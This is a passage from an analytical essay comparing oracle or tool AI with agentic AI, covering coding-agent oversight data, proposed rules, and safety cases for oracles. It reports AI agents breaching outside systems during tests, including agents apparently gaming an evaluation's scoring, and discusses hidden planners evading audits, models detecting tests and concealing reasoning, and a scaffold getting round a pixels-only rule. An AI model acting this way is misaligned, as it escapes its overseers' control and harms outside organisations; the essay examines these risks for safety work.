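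Branwen also gives an example in which YouTube changed the training instead of adding a loop. It replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning. One of the engineers called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system could lead users "toward a different state". The system did better because it took account of how its recommendations changed people, which a disinterested system must not do. Branwen suspects that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, is similar, because Google probably tests versions of it on drivers and keeps whichever they use most.

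Branwen also argues that agents learn better. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that no human game contained. A program that only predicts human moves can also fail badly against a strategy so poor that no human would play it, because its data contain no examples. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should at least match the best tool.

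As he notes, that last argument holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument also has no bearing on which system is safer. He uses "action" very broadly, to include a network choosing which part of an image to examine and a training program choosing which example to use next. A system can make choices like these without any preference about the outside world, so a tool could have many of the advantages on his list.

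### Services and oracles as alternatives

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that demand for AI doesn't have to lead to general-purpose agents with goals of their own. Customers want a translation, a spacecraft design or a diagnosis, and separate services could supply each. One service would develop new services, so the collection could become as general as any single agent and keep improving. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. It includes agents with limited tasks, such as self-driving cars, but he sees no compelling reason to build a self-modifying agent that does everything.

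Drexler accepts that competition will give machines control where speed is decisive, as in missile defence and financial trading. He expects people to keep the strategic decisions, since an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. A general can take time to choose among them and still approve a strategy that allows a very fast response. But Drexler also concedes that good AI services would make dangerous general agents easier to build.

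Steve Byrnes replies to Branwen in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He argues that if an oracle isn't capable enough, people can ask it how to build a better one. He also argues that however capable a safe AI becomes, somebody will always be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one, so humanity has to agree on a stopping point eventually. He thinks oracles are a good place to stop, partly because turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent should be harder than removing the restraints from an existing agent. Byrnes assumes that somebody has solved the problem of making oracles honest. In 2022 he added a note that the essay contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

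### The record from 2023 to 2026

Branwen's economic prediction has held up well. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and its report in 2026. The report analyses about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people with Claude Code, a scaffold around Anthropic's language models. Its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In a separate study, Anthropic found that among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code works before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so it probably reflects users' growing willingness to leave the agent alone as well as better models. Anthropic sells Claude Code, but independent researchers also describe an incentive to leave agents alone. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*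 (2026) notes that letting an agent use tools without approval frees the developer to work on something else.

Some of the work would hardly be possible if a person had to check all of it. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a project in which AI translated 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A programmer who checked 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours to check the result, which is more than a year of full-time work.

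Byrnes expected the technological barrier to be "probably not that high", and for language models it was low, because the basic loop takes only a few lines of code. Drexler's predictions have held up better than that barrier, since coding agents mostly carry out limited tasks that people set, and the people remain fairly active. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46 per cent of prompts. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found that developers were more likely to accept an agent's changes if somebody had stepped in along the way, although people may have stepped in mainly on changes that already looked promising.

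How much control this gives people is less clear. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users allow it more freedom. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring more burdensome were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. *SWE-chat* reports that code people left entirely to the agent contained 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when they shared the writing with it and 0.12 when they worked alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the worry that human oversight can become a formality.

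Of the survey responses about what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, 59 per cent mentioned limits on what the agent can do, ways to see what it is doing or ways to undo its actions. This is better news for supporters of tool AI because it shows that developers want restrained agents, though there is much less sign that they want to give up agents altogether.

### The incidents of 2026

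In 2026 agents from more than one laboratory entered or contacted outside systems without permission. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. Their developers believed the agents were isolated. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that three of Anthropic's models entered the systems of real organisations during badly configured evaluations.

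Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). In September an OpenAI agent made unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

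These incidents are strong evidence that developers can be wrong about what their agents can reach. A laboratory that claims its oracle has bounded affordances should expect skepticism, since two of the best-funded laboratories misjudged their own test environments within a few months.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether a disinterested oracle is possible. The systems involved could run commands, had been given tasks and had been trained partly by reinforcement learning. METR thought that the agents carried out the July attack mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. A predictor that learns only from a fixed set of past records has no such score to influence, and a predictor whose answers go only to human readers can't enter another computer by itself. We would expect agents to cause incidents like these whether or not anyone could build a safe oracle, so the incidents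 hardly change the odds that somebody can.

OpenAI's response in September shows that a company can take tools away from its models as well as add them. But OpenAI acted only after its own agents had caused trouble, and its response doesn't show that it would give up agents permanently while its rivals kept theirs.

### How an oracle could reduce the risk from other agents

The most direct use of an honest oracle is as a guardrail that estimates the harm from each action an agent proposes, which is how LawZero intends to use one. Automatic checks on agents already exist, but they miss some harmful actions. The programmer Simon Willison considers an automatic approval mode for coding agents better than asking people to approve every action, because people get tired and click "OK". But he notes that the mode would have failed to prevent the harmful action in 11 per cent of cases. If an agent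 attempted ten harmful actions, each with an independent 11 per cent chance of getting through, at least one would get through 69 per cent of the time.

An honest and very capable oracle might miss far fewer harmful actions. But the people running the agent would still have to send every action through the oracle, accept the delay and leave it on when it blocked something profitable. Someone who builds an agent to do harm will not install it. Drexler hopes that AI services would restrain such agents, but this depends on defenders having far greater resources than any attacker, and governments or companies would have to pay for those resources.

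An oracle could also help with safety research. Byrnes suggests asking it how to design a safe agent, but a reader of his essay replied that the hardest problem will already have been solved by the time such an oracle exists. That seems right about the system claim, but the oracle's advice could still help laboratories that are building agents anyway. They would need to check the advice or trust whoever built the oracle, and then adopt the safer design even if it was slower or more expensive. If the oracle estimated a 30 per cent chance that a laboratory's new training method would produce a hidden goal, the laboratory could disagree with the estimate.

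Oracles might help rivals reach an agreement as well. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes AI systems that trace a claim back to the original data, so that people can see how anyone knows it is true, and others that help large groups coordinate. Suppose two governments would both like to stop building dangerous agents, but each fears that the other will continue in secret. Compared with racing, a government gains 10 if both stop and loses 40 if it stops while the other cheats. If the probability of cheating is *p*, stopping is worthwhile when

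10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* > 0,

which means that *p* must be below 20 per cent. If inspectors' reports and electricity records led an oracle to put the probability at 5 per cent, both governments could stop.

Both would have to believe it, but neither is likely to trust an oracle the other built. They might train separate oracles on the same evidence and compare the answers, or let each other's engineers inspect the training. They would also have to let inspectors in, since the oracle can't estimate much without evidence. And an honest oracle would sometimes give an estimate of 30 per cent, which would destroy an agreement that might otherwise have survived. This is probably still the most valuable of the three uses, because it could restrain agents whose builders would never install a guardrail, though it also depends most on people outside the laboratory.

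### Rules that favour tools

Byrnes proposes that governments allow general AI only to "output pixels onto a screen". He would ban agents only if they have a general model of the world, so ordinary robots and other narrow automated systems would stay legal. He admits that he doesn't know exactly where to draw that line. Auditors could check his rule more easily than one requiring agents to have only a "low impact", but he doesn't claim that it would be easy to enforce everywhere and forever.

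A scaffold can get around the rule without breaking it, because a script can read the text on the screen and run it as a command while the AI still produces only pixels. So inspectors would have to examine everything that reads the screen, including software on customers' own computers. Another problem, raised by one of Byrnes's readers, is that a company or army that has gained from each upgrade to its automatic systems will insist that the next one is still narrow AI, especially if a competitor is about to make the same upgrade.

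Aguirre's proposal relies on computer chips and the courts instead. He uses "Tool AI" more broadly than Karnofsky did, to include some systems that act, as long as people can control them. He wants to avoid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he proposes that anyone who creates or operates such a system should be liable for the harm it causes, even if they are not at fault. Developers could escape this strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive. A highly capable oracle could qualify as passive, which would give companies a financial reason to prefer it.

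Liability would work best if the same company built the model and ran the agent. If a customer adds the agent loop, the customer has created the autonomous system, and a small firm or an individual could never pay for a catastrophe. A court might hold the oracle's developer partly responsible, but then the oracle's passivity would no longer protect the developer much. No one could collect damages after human extinction either. Aguirre himself says that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and he wants licences and regulation to follow.

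He would also limit the computation behind any model's output to 10^27 arithmetic operations, with a further limit on speed. These limits are much easier to verify than a rule about agency, because only a few companies can make the necessary chips, and the chips could report their location or stop working without a renewed licence. But the limits would apply equally to oracles, including one that had to be as capable as the agents it was guarding against.

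The limit would also have to fall over time. According to *From AGI to ASI*, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same result by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, 10^27 operations would achieve what takes 243 times as many today. To hold capability steady, governments would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 operations at which Aguirre would require companies to report a model. He acknowledges that the limit may need tightening and that computation might eventually become a poor guide to what an AI can do.

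People would also give up some benefits. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that scientists with powerful tools could achieve almost everything people want from more autonomous AI, though he accepts that cures for diseases would take longer. He replies that waiting is far less harmful than a mistake, because humanity can build the more powerful systems later if somebody shows how to do it safely, whereas extinction is permanent. This argument is persuasive for humanity as a whole, provided that the risk is not tiny and the delay reduces it. It is less persuasive to someone with a fatal illness, who might reasonably prefer to take the risk, and a government that adopted these rules would have to explain to such people why they should wait.

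## Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single theorem, test score, audit or trial result will settle whether to switch on a powerful oracle. In other industries, engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began requiring one from every offshore oil and gas installation in the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to write the case and the regulator can reject it, so the burden of proof is on the operator.

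### How a safety case works

A safety case for a passenger lift might claim that the cabin will not fall. It would state the context, such as a limit of eight people and inspections by a mechanic twice a year. The argument might be that the cabin can fall only if every cable breaks and the emergency brake also fails. The evidence would include load tests on the cables and drop tests on the brake. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Without an argument, many cable tests could look convincing even if nobody had tested the brake.

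A defeater is a specific reason why part of the case might be wrong. For the lift, one defeater is that water leaking into the shaft could rust both the cables and the brake. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for an AI system and lists its defeaters in a table. One is that two claims about what the system cannot do rest on the same substitute test instead of on independent evaluations. The paper treats an unresolved defeater as a sign that the case needs more evidence or argument, not that the case will fail. That is sensible for planning research, but someone who has to approve or reject an oracle on a particular day should count each unresolved defeater as a way the oracle might go wrong.

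In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. An oracle could be the adviser in another system's safety case, but its assessment of its own safety would be weak evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, recommended using such cases to demonstrate safety to decision-makers.

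OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

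Two of the guidelines would also be useful for an oracle. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds beyond which they will not proceed. They should also keep the model's written reasoning away from automated graders, since grading it could teach the model to hide things in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the full set would be far better than current practice but doubted it would be enough. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

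### A specimen case for an oracle

Suppose a developer wants to run an oracle for one year. The top claim in the safety case is the system claim, that the oracle will not itself cause an existential catastrophe during that year. The stated context is that the oracle's only output is a whole-number percentage, its weights stay fixed, it has no network connection, and 10,000 vetted people may ask it questions. If the developer changes any of these conditions, the case lapses and a new one is needed.

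The argument is organized by the ways the oracle could do harm. The oracle might act directly, which the bounds on its affordances should prevent. Otherwise it could do harm only through its readers, by giving a wrong or slanted answer or by choosing among self-fulfilling ones. Disinterest removes the motive for slanting answers, and honesty and calibration limit errors. Guarded release, which combines the guardrail with the published selection rule, should stop any remaining dangerous answers.

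| Branch | Best available evidence | Strongest reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded affordances | Machine-checked proofs about the code around the network | Leading laboratories have misjudged what their own systems could reach |
| Disinterest | A training method that never rewards consequences, steady answers when testers change the stakes, and clean audits | Training might favour hidden planners by accident, and a planner could recognise tests and escape audits |
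| Honesty and calibration | A long record of forecasts scored against real events | No such record exists for disasters that have never happened |
| Guarded release | Proofs that the code applies the threshold and the selection rule, with adversarial tests | The guardrail relies on the oracle's own estimates of harm |

The first branch is the strongest, because people know how to verify ordinary code. However, the bounds only restrict the oracle to acting through its readers, and a minister who reads "1 per cent" instead of "40 per cent" may approve a disastrous experiment. The safety case therefore depends mostly on disinterest. LawZero called its argument of July 2026 a "formal safety case", but here it supports only the second branch. If the critics who think that hard questions require goal pursuit are right, that branch would be false despite all the evidence in the second row.

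Guarded release is currently weak, but the developer could strengthen it by having a separate team train the guardrail on different records. This would help against a chance flaw in one network, but not if both teams' records left out the same kind of danger.

The narrow context also makes the safety case easier to write. An oracle that gives only percentages never writes a plan, so the case needs no branch on whether it discloses a plan's side effects. If the developer let it write prose, the case would need that branch, and the first branch would be much weaker because a page of text can contain a working program or a persuasive lie.

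### What the other two claims would need

The use claim and the world claim require every branch of the specimen case, plus several more that depend mostly on people rather than on the machine.

| Claim | Further branch | Who has to keep it true |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Attackers cannot get access, alone or by pooling answers | The staff who vet and monitor users |
| Use | Nobody copies the weights | Employees and security teams |
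| Use | Nobody builds a dangerous agent on the oracle | Customers, and whoever watches for long chains of questions |
| Use | Approved users do not use their advantage to seize power | Courts, legislatures and the press |
| World | Defenders consult the oracle, believe it and act in time | Governments and companies |
| World | Nobody builds an agent that the defenders cannot contain | Rival laboratories and their governments |

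These branches weaken with time even if the oracle never changes. Suppose 100 employees have access to the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking them. The chance of a leak is about 1 per cent in the first year and nearly 10 per cent over ten years. Better software might lower the risk, but the developer would also have to hire carefully, treat people well and limit how many have access.

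The world claim is also hard to support because one laboratory's safety case is no evidence about the others. If five laboratories each run an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 4.9 per cent. If one of them switches to a perfectly safe oracle that does nothing to restrain the rest, the chance falls only to 3.9 per cent.

According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. If all the leading developers accepted the limits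 and somebody enforced them, the world claim would gain a supporting argument that no single laboratory could provide.

### When safeguards fail together

A safety case might rely on three safeguards against a hidden goal: a training method to prevent it, an audit to find it, and a guardrail to block the false answers it would produce. The goal does harm only if all three fail. If each fails 5 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail 0.05³ of the time, or 0.0125 per cent.

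But a single cause might defeat all three safeguards. Training might occasionally produce a general planner clever enough to hide from the audit, and the same planner might supply the guardrail's estimates. Suppose this happens in 2 per cent of cases, while each safeguard still fails 5 per cent of the time overall. The three then fail together just over 2 per cent of the time, about 160 times as often as the first calculation suggested. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled almost all of the backup generators.

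A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the figure at 2 per cent, even if it never failed for any other reason. A safeguard that failed half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 1 per cent. Developers should therefore consider why a new safeguard would fail at least as carefully as how often.

The arithmetic is different for the four branches of the specimen case, because the claim needs all of them. If each branch has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 3.9 per cent. An easy mistake is to multiply the four figures, as if the branches were backups for one another, which gives one in 100 million.

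*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far seven methods of making AI safe share their weaknesses. It lists seven general conditions under which a method might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model learning early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals, and assesses which methods each condition would threaten. It finds that three of the cheapest methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, share almost all their failure modes, so a developer who used all three would gain much less protection than from three methods that fail independently.

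The Scientist AI and one other method had the fewest failure modes, and Dung and Mai considered the Scientist AI the more practical of the two. They think it isn't threatened by early pretence, the difficulty of grading answers, or the risk that lessons about good behaviour will generalise badly. Its main weakness is what they call the safety tax. They expect it to be substantially less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future, so companies would be tempted to use those instead. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to build it. In their text, they also count extreme growth in capability as a failure mode, because goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, but they mark this as unclear in their summary table.

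This verdict partly assumes what the specimen case has to show. Dung and Mai conclude that the Scientist AI avoids early pretence because a system without agency has no reason to pretend. That reasoning would fail if training accidentally produced a hidden planner. They also describe their analysis as exploratory, and it counts failure modes without estimating how likely each one is. The analysis better supports a more modest use of the Scientist AI, as a guardrail for conventional models. Its weaknesses differ from those of conventional models, so it could be valuable as an extra layer even if it were unreliable alone, though Dung and Mai leave open whether it might collude with the system it was monitoring.

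### How small a risk would count as eliminated

No safety case can show that a risk is exactly zero, so anyone who says that tool AI "eliminates" existential risk has to say how small the remaining risk must be. One reasonable threshold is the existential risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 at about one in 10,000 per century, or roughly one in a million per year. If an oracle added much less risk than that, its developers could fairly say they had eliminated the existential risk from the oracle itself.

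This standard is not especially strict. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, not counting people who would have been born later. Few regulators would accept that from a new machine unless its benefits were enormous.

An oracle could still be worth running at a higher risk. Suppose the world otherwise faces a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI over ten years, and an oracle would lower this to 4 per cent but add a 0.01 per cent risk of its own. A government that accepted these figures would have a strong reason to use the oracle, but it could not say that the oracle had eliminated existential risk.

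The harder problem is that the safety case itself might contain a mistake. Let *r* be the risk if the argument is sound, *s* the risk if it has a serious flaw, and *d* the chance that it has one. The total risk is

(1 − *d*)*r* + *ds*.

Suppose the argument gives *r* as one in a billion, but there is a 3 per cent chance that it has a serious flaw and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then about 0.03 per cent, which is 300 times Ord's yearly figure for natural hazards. Lowering *r* to one in a trillion would not noticeably reduce the total, because it cannot fall below *ds*.

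Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about the calculations showing that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. Expert calculations sometimes fail badly. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium inside it would not react.

A flaw in the argument doesn't make disaster certain, since plenty of software is harmless without any safety case. For a weak oracle, *s* might be tiny. It would be much larger for one that far surpassed its users and advised governments, because people would have fewer ways to notice a mistake and more reason to rely on the answers. If *s* were 1 per cent for such an oracle, the specimen case would have to bring *d* down to about one in 10,000 to meet Ord's yearly figure. Given the doubts about disinterest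 alone, nobody could honestly claim a figure that low today.

A second argument for safety that rested on different assumptions would reduce the chance that the safety case fails. If each argument had a 3 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of both being flawed would be 0.09 per cent. But two arguments that relied on the same written description of harm could both fail because of one omission in that description.

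### Who should review the case

People who have spent years building a system tend to believe it is safe, and this can spoil a safety case even if nobody is dishonest. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave later found that the case had missed the key dangers, and that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

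A developer's own staff should look for flaws, since they know the system best. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review safety decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. But all of these people belong to the organisation whose product is under review. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and said that the companies building AI were not being nearly careful enough. Robinson thought the underlying problem was the companies' culture rather than particular rules. If he is right, requiring a safety case could improve the companies' paperwork without making their systems safer.

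Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an outside body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Li Jia (2026) reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the body would accredit independent auditors and support outside testing before release, but that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face its first assessments. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination.

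A testing body founded by AI companies could set useful common tests, but it would be judging its own founders. A government regulator would have a better claim to independence and could stop a company that refused to cooperate, but it might lack the skill. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt whether the existing American testing centre has enough expertise or money to examine frontier models properly.

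Access matters as much as independence. Someone who sees only the finished document can check its logic but can't tell whether the developer discarded five versions of the oracle before one passed. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access. Reviewers of an oracle would need at least that, along with the training records, permission to publish their findings, and fees that don't depend on their verdict. A separate group could be paid specifically for finding defeaters. Reviewers from other countries should take part too, since a catastrophe would also affect their countries.

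Regulators could also test the reviewers by planting serious mistakes in some of the cases they receive. If reviewers found 80 per cent of these mistakes, their approval would lower a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw to about 2.2 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for audits of hidden goals. That reduction would be well worth having, but the remaining chance would still be about 200 times the one in 10,000 that the specimen case would need.
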